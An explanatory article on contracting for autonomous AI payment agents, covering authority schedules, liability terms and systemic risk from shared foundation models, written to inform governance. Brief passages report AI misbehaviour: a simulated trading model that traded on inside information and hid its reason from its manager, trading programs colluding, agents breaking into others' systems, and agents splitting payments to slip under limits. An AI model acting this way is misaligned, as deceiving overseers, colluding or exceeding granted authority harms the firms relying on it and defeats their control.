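# Contract terms for autonomous AI agents and their limits against systemic risk

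## AI agents, the companies behind them and what a contract does

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools that change things outside it. Businesses use agents to handle support requests, update customer records, write software and pay bills, often without a person approving each step. In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in summer 2025, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 30 widely used agents, cites the survey but warns that such figures are prone to hype.

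Contracts between the companies that build, sell and use AI agents can set out what an agent may do, who can stop it and who pays when something goes wrong. These contracts have limits, because an agent can harm people who didn't sign them and one fault can affect many companies at once.

Regulators have not agreed on a definition of "AI agent". The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that no consensus exists. The European Commission notes that EU law does not define the term, although the EU's rules for AI systems and models still apply to agents.

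### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot produces text, so its bad advice or faulty code usually causes harm only when somebody acts on it. An agent can cause harm directly, as Staufer and colleagues point out. The legal scholar Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares language models to copilots and agents to autopilots.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, locate the difference in who decides what. The user keeps "goal autonomy", the freedom to say what the system is for. The agent has "solution autonomy", the freedom to work out how. A finance manager might tell an agent to pay the invoices due this week and leave it to work out which invoices those are, which records to check and in what order. Because nobody wrote those steps down in advance, Reed and colleagues argue, the agent's actions can be unexpected. (Words such as "choose"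 and "decide" are shorthand for computation here and imply no human-like intention.)

The model at the centre of an agent only produces output, mostly text, and the software around it acts on that output. Suppose an invoice arrives by email. The software sends the model the invoice, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with the name of a tool and the details needed to use it, such as a purchase order number to look up. The software runs the lookup and sends the result back to the model. This loop repeats until the model outputs a request to pay a specific sum to a specific account, which the software passes to the bank using the company's own credentials. Engineers call each of these requests a tool call. Some tool calls only fetch information, while others, like this payment, move money.

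IMDA separates two features that people tend to run together. An agent's action-space is the range of things its tools and permissions allow. Its autonomy is how freely it can decide when and how to act. An agent that can read invoices but has no access to the bank cannot pay the wrong one, however loosely its instructions are written. Autonomy also depends on how closely people are involved:

- A person directs and approves every step.
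- A person approves significant steps, such as making a payment, and can take over at any time.
- A person approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount.
- Nobody approves anything beforehand, though someone may audit the results.

Human involvement can also drop after launch. Staufer and colleagues found that on business platforms, staff configure an agent's triggers and safeguards by hand. Once the agent is live, a new email or a changed database entry may trigger it with no human involvement in the task.

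### One payment and the companies behind it

A hypothetical manufacturer buys parts from many vendors and pays $120,000 a year for a payment agent. The agent reads invoices, compares them with purchase orders and issues up to 30 payments a minute through the manufacturer's bank. The contract sets limits on those payments. At full speed, the agent could issue 1,800 an hour, far more than a clerk could check. If payments averaged $4,000, it could pay out $120,000 in one minute, as much as the manufacturer pays for the agent in a year.

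Three companies are involved in each payment. The model provider trains the AI model and sells access to it. The agent supplier builds the payment agent on that model and sells it or runs it for customers. The manufacturer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent in its own operations.

Suppose the agent swaps two digits of an account number. The money goes to a small firm that has never dealt with the manufacturer. That firm's bank suspects fraud and freezes the account, so the firm misses its payroll. The firm is an outsider, meaning a person or organisation that the agent can harm and that has no contract with the deployer or its suppliers.

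The model provider has a model-access agreement with the agent supplier, which has a subscription agreement with the manufacturer. The small firm with the frozen account has no contract with any of these three companies. The vendor that should have received the money also has no contract with the agent supplier, but it is better placed because its purchase contract entitles it to payment from the manufacturer, whatever the agent did.

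HubSpot's Breeze is a real example of this structure. Staufer and colleagues report that at the end of 2025 it ran only on OpenAI's models, HubSpot supplied the platform, and business customers set up their own agents from templates. HubSpot could not foresee every use, and its customers could not inspect how the underlying model behaved. Reed and colleagues see the same split in AI supply chains generally, where developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, while users know their own business but may never hear of those weaknesses. One company can also fill two roles, as OpenAI does when it builds an agent on its own model.

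The names for these roles vary between documents. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act uses "provider" for both a company that develops a model and one that develops a finished system. A "downstream provider" is one that builds a model into an AI system, whether the model is its own or supplied by another company under contract.

| Role | In the payment example | EU AI Act | Reed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
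| Model provider | Sells access to the model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Developer |
| Agent supplier | Builds and sells the payment agent | Provider of an AI system; often a downstream provider | Deployer |
| Deployer | The manufacturer | Deployer | User |
| Outsider | The firm with the frozen account | No defined term | Recipient (a wider group, which can include customers) |

"Deployer" is the word most likely to cause trouble, since it can mean either the seller of an agent or the buyer.

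For now, companies make the promises in an agent contract, and the agent itself is not a party anywhere in the chain. In ordinary law an agent is a person who acts for someone else, and software does not count as an agent in that sense. Kolt cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American law, under which computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The drafters limited that statement to the present, and some scholars dispute it.

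### What the contract can do

A contract can set duties, but ordinary software subscriptions set rather few. A law-firm update on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, describes a standard model in which the seller supplies a platform "as is", promises that it will be available a certain percentage of the time, and leaves the customer responsible for everything done with it. The lawyers think this model suits a tool that makes suggestions but fits badly with one that acts. They would borrow from outsourcing contracts, under which a company pays another firm's staff to run a function such as invoice processing. Such a contract for an agent would list its tasks and the limits of its authority. It would also include a warranty, a promise that something is true or that work will meet a stated standard. For example, the seller might warrant that the agent's work will meet the standard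 expected of people doing the same job.

Failing to keep a contractual promise is a breach. The usual remedy is damages, money meant to put the other party where it would have been had the promise been kept. Whether there is a breach depends on the wording of the promise. If the agent supplier warranted that payments would go only to accounts on an approved list, the misdirected payment is a breach. If it promised only 99.99% availability, the manufacturer may have no claim on that promise for the lost money, because the agent was available.

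Damages are paid after the harm, while rights to inspect and stop the agent can work before it, or at least during it. An audit right might let the manufacturer read the agent's decision logs and check a sample of payments each month. A stop right lets a party suspend the agent at once. Speed matters because the payment agent can send up to 1,800 more payments if its supplier takes an hour to act on a request to stop.

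Contracts also move losses from one company to another. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a specified kind of claim. If the small firm sued the manufacturer over its frozen account, an indemnity covering that kind of claim would pass the cost to the agent supplier. According to the Mondaq update, many software contracts offer much narrower indemnities, sometimes covering only claims that the product infringes someone's intellectual property. A liability cap, by contrast, limits how much one party must pay the other under the contract. A cap of one year's fees would be $120,000 here, and the manufacturer would have to absorb any loss above that or recover the money elsewhere. These terms determine which company bears a loss without reducing the loss itself, though they may give that company a reason to prevent the next one.

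A contract's last job is to provide evidence for a later dispute. The signed document records what each side promised, and a duty to keep logs preserves the invoice the agent received, the tool calls it made and any approval a person gave. Asking the agent afterwards why it paid the wrong account is unreliable. A language model will produce a plausible explanation on request, but Reed and colleagues warn that this explanation may not match what led to the decision.

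Contract terms generally bind, and can be enforced by, only the companies that agreed to them, a rule lawyers call privity. So the small firm cannot sue on the agent supplier's warranty, demand the logs or use the stop right. Many legal systems make exceptions, for instance where the parties clearly meant to benefit a third person, but a stranger whose account number differs by two digits is unlikely to qualify. The rule also protects the small firm, because a liability cap agreed between the manufacturer and the agent supplier does not by itself limit what the firm can claim from either of them under the general law.

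Privity also limits claims between companies in the chain. The manufacturer normally cannot enforce the model-access agreement, even when a defect in the model caused the error, because it is not a party to that agreement. It has to claim against the agent supplier, which may then claim against the model provider. Each claim falls under a different contract with its own liability cap.

### Systemic risk and a large loss

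Systemic risk is the risk that failures spread or coincide so widely that a whole sector or public service stops working properly. If the payment agent emptied the manufacturer's accounts overnight, the manufacturer might go bankrupt and some of its vendors would suffer badly, but other manufacturers would still pay their bills, so the failure would not be systemic. A faulty model update that made payment agents at thousands of companies hold back every invoice for four days would be systemic, even though none of those companies would lose very much. Vendors across the sector would run short of cash in the same week, and some would be unable to pay their own staff or suppliers.

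The faulty update is an example of a common failure, in which one fault hits many organisations at once. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they reviewed relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so an outage or a drop in safety at one provider could affect many products together. This is evidence of shared dependence, but it does not show how much would stop working. Nine of the 30 agents let users pick models from different providers, which may reduce the disruption if customers can switch in time. Failures can also spread from one system to the next. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain agent that makes up a stock figure, leading other agents to order too much or too little.

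"Systemic risk" has a narrower, technical meaning in European law. The EU AI Act defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models of that kind. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of companies that build on a model and use it.

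The EU AI Act applies the label "systemic risk" to models, but agents can affect which models get it, because the European Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when it designates them. The label does not always match the risk of a sector-wide failure. A bug in a popular payment agent built on a modest model could stall payments across a sector and still fall outside the Act's definition. A company could use a designated model to tidy up meeting notes and add almost nothing to the risk of such a failure. Parties who write "systemic risk" into a contract need to say whether they mean the legal category or the risk of a sector-wide failure.

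## Judging whether a deployment adds to systemic risk

A payment agent that gets one payment in 10,000 wrong may be a good purchase for a manufacturer and still add to the risk of a sector-wide failure. Its error rate doesn't show whether many companies' agents will fail at the same time or whether one agent's mistakes will cause mistakes elsewhere, and systemic risk depends on both.

The argument that agentic AI is a leading source of systemic risk rests on four mechanisms: similar models act alike, many companies depend on a few providers, failures pass between connected agents, and agents work too fast for people to step in. Most of the evidence comes from finance, where the term "systemic risk" originated and where central banks have begun to watch agents closely.

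### How agents could cause a sector-wide failure

Investors who give similar models the same news may get the same advice to sell. Their sales push the price down, and the lower price gives other agents a reason to sell. Scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system, have warned of this pattern, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. The Bank of England also thinks agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even when each agent works as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

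Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, applied the idea to bank deposits in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026. Until now a customer had to order each transfer, but an agent could spot a better interest rate, or signs of trouble at the bank, and move the money at once. If many customers used similar agents, Barr said, a bank run could unfold in minutes, faster than banks can manage their cash or regulators can intervene. His remarks appear in Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026).

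A parts vendor could suffer the same way if payment agents at 50 manufacturers read a news story about its debts and withheld payment on its invoices until its finances were clearer. Each manufacturer would have protected itself, but the vendor would lose its income and go bankrupt. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) calls behaviour like this "emergent", meaning that it arises from interaction and can't be deduced from a single component. Testing one payment agent on its own would not reveal it.

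Dependence on a few providers creates a different risk, which is that a model fails or becomes unavailable. An outage or a bad update would affect every agent built on the same model, and nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues reviewed depend on three model families. Access can also end for political reasons. In June 2026, a US export-control order led one provider to suspend two advanced models.

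Shared dependence can be hard to see from inside one company. The manufacturer's payment agent, its bank's fraud filter and its vendors' invoicing software might all run on the same model, even if they come from three different suppliers. Reed and colleagues say that companies in an AI supply chain often keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons.

Failures spread between firms long before AI agents existed. *A Policymaker's View Of Financial Stability* (Cook, 2025), a speech by a Federal Reserve governor, describes how this happened after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. The collapse left a fund unable to pay its investors the $1 a share they expected, which set off a run on similar funds. The funds then pulled back from the short-term debt that car finance companies relied on. With less credit available, car sales fell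 sharply, and unemployment in Michigan rose above 14% in 2009.

Agents add new kinds of links to such chains. An agent can pass on a false figure, as in IMDA's stock example, but it can also bring in other agents as assistants, and Reed and colleagues warn that some of those may be untrustworthy. They add that some risks come from how components from different companies interact. No single company creates these risks, and they may not appear until the agent is in use.

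Speed makes all of this worse because people have less time to notice a problem and stop it. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) quotes Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, as saying in June 2026 that relying on a person to oversee every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic". Reed and colleagues similarly conclude that regulators' habit of reviewing conduct after the event does little to manage risk when the agent has long since acted.

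### The arithmetic of common failure

Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, so that one firm's failure has no bearing on another's, the expected number is 100 × 1%, or one a year. The chance that exactly *k* firms fail is

C(100, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(100 − *k*)

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* firms out of 100. The formula gives a 37% chance that no firm fails and a 37% chance that exactly one does. Adding up the results for every *k* from 10 to 100 gives about 0.000000076, or one chance in 13 million that ten or more firms fail in the same year.

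Suppose all 100 firms depend on one model, which has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and every firm fails if the model does. The expected number of firm failures per year is still one, but each year there is a 99% chance that no firm fails and a 1% chance that all 100 fail together.

A risk manager at any one of these firms would see no difference between the two situations, since the firm's own chance of failing is 1% in both. Only someone looking at all 100 firms could see it.

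Spreading the firms over several models helps but involves a tradeoff. If four unrelated models serve 25 firms each, all 100 firms are extremely unlikely to fail together, but a failure of at least 25 is more likely than with one model.

| How the 100 firms depend on models | Expected failures a year | Chance that 10 or more fail | Chance that all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared model, independent failures | 1 | About 1 in 13 million | Practically zero |
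| Four unrelated models, 25 firms each | 1 | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| One shared model | 1 | 1% | 1% |

Whether four models are safer than one therefore depends on how much failure the sector can withstand. Four are much safer if customers of 25 failed firms can turn to the other 75, but less safe than one if the whole sector stops working when a quarter of its firms do. The benefit also requires the four models to fail independently, which is doubtful if they run in the same data centres or share the same software.

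Sharing a model can also make each firm safer, because a large provider can afford better engineers and more testing than 100 firms working separately. Suppose the provider's model has only a 0.1% chance of failing in a year. Each firm is then ten times safer, and the expected number of failures drops from one a year to one every ten years. But the chance that all 100 firms fail together is now one in 1,000, about 13,000 times the chance that ten or more would fail in the independent case. The firms' choices, though each is sensible on its own, together create a risk that none of them had before.

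Real firms rarely depend on a model so completely. If half of them can switch to another model or go back to manual work in time, the same fault stops 50 firms instead of 100. The 1% is also an assumption, since nobody has published a reliable yearly failure rate for a model that thousands of businesses share. Short outages are far more common than faults that do lasting damage.

### The Federal Reserve authors' model

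Nagaraj and Lee (2026) build this reasoning into a mathematical theory in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Sriram Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper is preliminary and the views in it are their own.

Nagaraj and Lee begin with the way banks estimate losses on loans. A bank multiplies the chance that a borrower defaults by the share of the loan it would then lose and by the amount owed. For an agent, they multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", which is how far the harm reaches. For example, the payment agent might have a 1% chance each year of running out of control for 20 minutes. At 30 payments a minute and $4,000 a payment, it would send out $2.4 million. If the manufacturer could recover half, the expected harm would be 1% × 50% × $2.4 million,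 or $12,000 a year.

That calculation is routine for one agent, but less so when many agents share a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other products build on. Nagaraj and Lee assume that a fault in that model reaches all the agents at once, and they measure the danger by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases.

If the 100 firms fail independently, an average of 4.4 fail in the worst 1% of years. With 10,000 independent firms, that average falls to about 1.3% of the firms, because good and bad luck even out over a larger group. If one model serves them all, every firm fails in the worst 1% of years, whether there are 100 firms or 10,000. Nagaraj and Lee call the part of the risk that does not shrink as the number of firms grows a "floor".

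Contagion is assessed separately. A fault may start in one agent and spread through its connections to others, and how far it spreads depends on how many further agents each failed agent brings down on average. Suppose each agent in a network sends messages to 20 others, and a corrupted message has a 10% chance of corrupting the agent that receives it. One failure then leads to two more on average, those two lead to four, and the fault may keep spreading until it runs out of agents to reach. If better checks cut the chance to 2%, each failure leads to only 0.4 more on average, and the chain dies out after about 1.7 failures, including the first (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + ... = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4)). In simple models like this one, the threshold between the two outcomes is an average of one further failure per failed agent.

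Segmentation and variety can keep a network on the safe side of the threshold. Segmentation means cutting or restricting connections between groups of agents, so that a fault in one group stays there. Variety means using agents different enough that an attack on one does not work on the next. But if all the agents still share a foundation model, a faulty update reaches each of them directly, so segmentation does not reduce that risk.

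If each agent gives some weight to what the others are doing, one agent's error leads the others to err too, and the total harm exceeds the sum of the original errors. In the simplest case, agents that give half their weight to their peers double the effect of any shock they all receive. Nagaraj and Lee also describe agents that follow their peers more closely under stress. Such agents can move together even if they share no model, so a sector that uses many different models would still be exposed. Because agents talk to each other in ordinary language, a compromised agent may also persuade another to do something harmful. Restricting technical connections won't contain that if agents can still send each other convincing messages.

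The strongest conclusion concerns harm that nobody can undo. Suppose the chance of an irreversible disaster is steady at rate Λ per year. The chance of at least one in *T* years is then

1 − e^(−Λ*T*)

A yearly risk of 1% comes to about 9.5% over ten years. The formula has no term for monitoring, so better monitoring doesn't change that figure in the model. Halving the yearly risk lowers it to 4.9%. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention works against irreversible shared harm, either by removing a dangerous ability from the agents or by ending the shared dependence before anything goes wrong.

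| Measure | Where it helps in the model | Does it lower the shared floor? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding more agents or backups on the same model | Separate errors in single agents | No |
| Detecting and reversing errors afterwards | Separate errors that someone can undo | No |
| Segmenting connections | Contagion, unless agents can persuade each other | No |
| Using different models across the sector | Contagion, and faults in one shared model | Yes, as far as it ends the shared dependence |
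| Removing a dangerous ability | Any harm that requires the ability | Yes |

Nagaraj and Lee take it as an axiom that review cannot intercept an irreversible action, and their conclusion that review is no substitute for prevention follows fairly directly. A deployer can sometimes make the axiom false. If the bank holds each large payment for an hour and a clerk can cancel it in that time, review does intercept the payment, and the conclusion no longer applies to it. A check that comes after an action has become irreversible is useless against the harm from that action, so the deployer needs to know when that happens.

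Nagaraj and Lee say they chose plausible numbers to illustrate how their model behaves and calibrated none of them to a real deployment or market. Computer simulations reproduce many of their formulas, which is a check on the mathematics but not evidence of how often real agents fail or how strongly their failures are linked. Nagaraj and Lee identify estimating those quantities as the main open problem.

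In the model, firms linked by contagion each spend too little on prevention, because part of the benefit goes to everyone else. The shortfall is largest at the firms whose failure would spread furthest. Contract writers should keep this incentive problem in mind.

### What central banks have observed

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November contains the most direct official statement about agents. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the UK financial system as a whole, wrote that AI agents had become more sophisticated since July. It said recent incidents showed how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting agents. It also said these developments were making cyber and operational risks more prominent, and making the financial system more interconnected through common technologies and providers.

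In July, the committee's summary in the previous edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) linked advances in AI to cyber and operational risk without singling out agents. By November, the committee was naming agents and their interactions. Officials' concerns had changed, which may or may not reflect a change in the risk.

Christine Lagarde, who heads both the European Central Bank (ECB) and the ESRB, spoke about agents in Frankfurt on 1 October 2026, in a speech the ECB published as *Where AI risks meet* (2026). She argued that dangers in trading, cybersecurity and geopolitics could reinforce each other, according to ECO's *Lagarde quer cooperação global para travar riscos da inteligência artificial* (2026). She was concerned that trading agents might act in ways that their human supervisors did not intend and could not detect.

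Her evidence on trading came from simulations. In one study, a model playing a trader at a fictional investment firm traded on inside information, although management disapproved of this, and then hid its reason for the trade from its manager. In another, trading programs in a simulated market learned to collude without communicating. Both experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but they don't measure how often it happens in real markets, where traders face compliance checks and other firms' strategies.

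Barr said that large banks already encounter AI agents trying to carry out transactions in customers' accounts, and that the banks cannot verify that an agent is genuine or that the customer agreed. He asked for strict authentication, explicit consent for each specific action and technical limits on what an agent can do. Infobae notes that he named no banks and gave no number of incidents. He was speaking for himself, not for the Federal Reserve Board.

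The officials agree on the mechanisms and offer a few early observations, but they have not reported a sector-wide failure caused by agents that businesses deployed. To study one mechanism, the Bank of England is working on Project Logos with the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. According to Business Quarter, the project puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in simulated markets.

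Research outside finance is at an even earlier stage. Darius and colleagues at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, constructed scenarios for an electricity grid and a welfare system. In the grid, they describe trading agents that herd together or quietly collude. They also describe markets that become chaotic when different kinds of agents interact, so variety among agents may cause problems too. The scenarios are useful for deciding what to look for, but they don't measure how likely these outcomes are.

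### A leading source or a growing one

Calling agentic AI a leading source of systemic risk means ranking it against other sources, such as excessive debt, cyberattacks and traditional bank runs. That requires some estimate of how likely agents are to cause a sector-wide failure and how bad it would be. None of the officials or researchers discussed here has produced one. They do have evidence about how much companies use agents, and it suggests that companies have given them limited authority so far.

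Lagarde cited a survey in which only 5% of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. The share that lets AI trade by itself could be lower, because some of these managers may only let AI make recommendations, which a person can still reject. But the 5% is a share of firms, not money, so if it includes a few very large managers, agents could influence far more than 5% of trades. Lagarde accepted that the share may rise.

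British figures look higher at first. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in UK finance, published a joint survey in October, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Business Quarter gives the results for agents:

- 80% of respondents used agents to support decisions that people still controlled.
- 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions.
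- 22% had agents with conditional autonomy.
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

The British survey covers financial services generally, where an agent might be sorting customer emails, while Lagarde's numbers concern investment decisions at asset managers, so the two don't contradict each other. For systemic risk, the jobs agents do matter more than how many firms have one. The Bank of England considers the use of agents to be limited for now in systemically important functions, the ones the rest of the financial system relies on.

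Officials also seem more worried, in the short run, about attackers who use AI. Both of the Bank of England's 2026 reports focus on cyber and operational risk when they discuss AI capabilities. Lagarde said that models released in late 2025 completed about a third of the steps in a simulated 32-step attack, while the newest completed all of them. The ESRB warned in July that the time between a software flaw first being exploited and its automated exploitation on a large scale could shrink from weeks to hours. ECO reports that the ESRB expects attackers to have the advantage in the short and medium term, because banks must test a patch before installing it on a vital system and attackers have no such duty.

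The Bank of England was less certain in July, saying it was unclear whether better AI strengthened attackers or defenders, according to Cyprus Mail. It expected financial firms to update their software more often and pointed out that updates can themselves disrupt operations. If thousands of firms rush to install the same update, a mistake in it affects all of them.

CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that 87% of the contacts the Federal Reserve surveyed for its November report named AI as a notable risk to the financial system. This is weak support for "leading", because the worries CNA lists are cyberattacks, complicated financing of AI companies, and a fall in share prices if AI profits disappoint. Barr said that the debt of the seven largest AI companies would probably pass $800 billion by the end of the year. A crash in AI shares could do enormous damage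 even if no agent had made a mistake.

Cyberattacks can't be fully separated from the risk posed by agents, because attackers can use agents too. Agents from AI laboratories have also broken into other organisations' systems this year, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. The case for calling "agentic AI" a leading source of systemic risk is fairly strong if the term covers every agent in the world, including those used by attackers, but much weaker if it covers only the agents that businesses use in their own operations. Contracts between a deployer and its suppliers mostly concern these business agents, since attackers are not party to them.

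There is good evidence that deployed agents are a growing source of systemic risk, but not that they are a leading one. Companies are giving agents more to do, the agents rely on a small number of models, and central banks have started to treat interactions between agents as a separate subject. As recently as November 2025, Cook called AI in financial trading a longer-term issue that could make the system either more or less stable. A year later, Barr described agents as close to gaining access to customers' accounts.

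Better data could quickly change the verdict. Useful data would include the share of payments or trades that agents carry out without approval, how those agents are divided among models, and how often agents at different firms make the same mistake on the same day. If a large share of a country's supplier payments depended on one model, with no practical alternative, "leading" would be a fair description for that sector even before anything went wrong.

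### Questions a deployer can answer about its own agent

A manufacturer can learn a good deal about whether its own agent adds to systemic risk, even though it cannot calculate that risk for its whole sector.

**Who else uses the same model?** The agent supplier should know which model the payment agent runs on, roughly how many of its customers are in the same industry, and whether they all receive an update on the same day. The manufacturer can ask its bank and its largest vendors similar questions. If the bank's fraud filter runs on the same model as the payment agent, one fault might both create a bad payment and let it through. The same could happen if the manufacturer buys a second agent to check the first and both run on the same model.

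The answers matter most to the people who depend on the payments. If a vendor sells equal amounts to ten manufacturers and one of them uses a payment agent that stalls for a week, a tenth of the vendor's income for that week is delayed. If all ten use the same agent, all of that income is delayed while the vendor's wages are still due. A manufacturer that learns its competitors have all bought the same agent has a good reason to keep another way of paying and to test it occasionally.

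**What does the agent connect to?** The manufacturer should list the systems in which the agent can make changes and identify any other software that acts on those changes before a person sees them. For example, a vendor's agent might ship goods as soon as it receives a payment notice, even if the notice is false. Each automatic link like this lets an error spread further, but a simple check, such as comparing the notice with the bank balance, may stop it.

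The agent's information sources deserve the same attention. An agent that holds back invoices whenever a popular credit-rating service downgrades a vendor will act at the same moment as every other agent with that rule. The manufacturer could make its agent behave a little less like the others by having it ask a person in such cases or spread its response over several days.

**How fast can someone reverse what the agent does?** The manufacturer needs to know how long it takes to notice an error, how long it takes to stop the agent, and how long before a payment becomes final. If noticing and stopping take 20 minutes in total, the agent can send 600 payments, worth $2.4 million, before it halts. Some bank transfers are final within seconds, and if the agent uses those, the manufacturer must ask 600 recipients to send the money back. If the payments wait in a queue for an hour before they leave,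 the manufacturer can cancel all 600 without losing any money, though the queue delays payments by an hour.

A plan that works for one company may fail when many need it at once. A bank can probably handle 600 payment recall requests from one customer. If the same fault strikes 1,000 manufacturers on the same morning, banks will face 600,000 requests, and the recall period each company relied on may run out before the banks reach its requests.

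## Defining what the agent may do

The harm a payment agent can do before someone stops it depends on how much it may pay and to whom. Companies set these limits in an authority schedule, the part of a contract that lists what the agent may do, with which systems and up to what amounts. The schedule also sets approval triggers, the conditions under which the agent must wait for a person's consent.

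### From licensing software to delegating authority

Outsourcing contracts need to list what the supplier may do because its staff may be spending the customer's money. Ordinary software licences rarely contain such a list. The Mondaq update favours outsourcing terms for agents and proposes adopting two lists from those contracts. The "delegation of authority" covers what the supplier may use agents to do. For example, an agent might be allowed to offer a customer a service call but not a refund. The "policy guardrails" cover how the agents work, including when they must stop and ask a person.

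Software licence terms may still suit a company that builds its own agents with a general-purpose toolkit, because it controls most of what they do. The manufacturer bought a finished payment agent and can change little about how it works, so it is closer to a company that has hired an outside firm.

The outsourcing model also changes how the parties measure performance. The supplier might promise that the agent will process 99% of invoices correctly against the purchase order, rather than that it will be available 99.99% of the time. A 99% target still allows ten errors in every 1,000 invoices, or $40,000 of wrong payments at an average of $4,000 each. Because the target limits only how often the agent errs, the manufacturer also needs the authority schedule to limit how much an error can cost.

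### Why suppliers want a clear schedule too

Mayer Brown's *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies that sell agents, recommends that suppliers include a detailed schedule for their own protection. If the contract leaves the agent's scope vague, a court may decide the scope itself, or judge the supplier's care against everything the agent could foreseeably do. If the manufacturer connected the payment agent to its payroll system and the agent paid everyone twice, for example, the supplier could use a clear schedule to show that payroll was never part of the agent's job.

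A clear scope also makes it safer for the supplier to give a warranty. Many suppliers disclaim all liability for what their agents do, and customers often accept this during a product trial. Mayer Brown warns that experienced buyers take such a disclaimer as a sign that the supplier doesn't trust its product. The firm suggests a narrower warranty that the agent will operate materially within its defined scope when the customer uses it under specified conditions. The supplier would exclude misuse, the customer's own configuration and failures of other companies' systems.

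Customers and suppliers disagree about what the customer is buying. The Mondaq update recommends that the supplier warrant the agent's work as if people had done it. Mayer Brown advises suppliers to resist being treated as professionals. It says they could state that the product is "merely a technology tool" and require the customer to have a person review consequential decisions.

A buyer should check any requirement for human review against the authority schedule. If the schedule lets the agent pay invoices up to $10,000 on its own, but another clause requires a person to review every payment, the buyer cannot use the agent as intended. The buyer may also have accepted responsibility for any payment that nobody reviewed.

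### Writing the schedule

The law firm Bristows advises companies to define what an agent can do as well as what it can access. "Access to the bank portal" could cover reading a balance, sending a payment, adding a payee and raising the account's payment limit. The manufacturer wants its agent to do only the first two.

A short schedule for the payment agent might look like this:

| Item | Term |
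|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Read invoices, match them to purchase orders and pay those that match |
| Forbidden actions | Add vendors, edit bank details, change its own limits, borrow money or agree to new terms |
| Systems and data | The invoice inbox, the purchasing system (read only) and one bank account; no payroll or staff records |
| Amounts | Up to $10,000 per payment without approval, and no more than $250,000 in any rolling hour |
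| Counterparties | Vendors on the approved list, at the account recorded there |
| Other agents | None without the manufacturer's written consent; payments by any assistant agent count towards the same limits |
| Anything not listed | The agent does not act and asks a named person |

The items depend on each other. Limiting the agent to approved vendors does little if it can edit the vendor list. A fraudster could email new bank details in a vendor's name, and the agent could update the record and then pay an "approved" account. An agent could also get around a per-payment limit by settling a $25,000 invoice in three payments of less than $10,000 each. The parties can prevent this by applying the limit to the total of all payments on the same invoice.

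Such loopholes matter more with agents than with ordinary software. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* covers a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. The agencies say agents may meet a request in an unexpected way or find a technical loophole. They also warn that an attacker who takes over an agent inherits its excess privileges.

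Rules for an agent should also cover any other agents it can call on. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its draft guidance of 10 June 2026, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, recommends giving agents and their sub-agents only the permissions they need for their tasks, a principle known as least privilege. A shared limit on their combined activity is just as important. If the payment agent brought in nine assistants and each of the ten had its own hourly limit of $250,000, together they could pay out $2.5 million in an hour.

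No schedule covers every case. Suppose a vendor offers a 2% discount for payment within two days. Paying early would break none of the limits, but nobody has decided whether the agent may use the manufacturer's cash this way. If the contract permits whatever it doesn't forbid, the agent can take the discount and do anything else the parties didn't foresee. If the contract forbids everything unlisted, the manufacturer's money is safer, but the agent will stop at every unfamiliar invoice and leave vendors unpaid. Having the agent ask a named person is a reasonable compromise if that person must answer within a stated time. When the same question keeps coming up, the parties can add the answer to the schedule.

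The schedule also needs a rule for changes to the agent. The FSB's final guidance, published on 15 October, warns that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). The parties could therefore list the agent's tools by name and require a signed amendment before anyone adds another.

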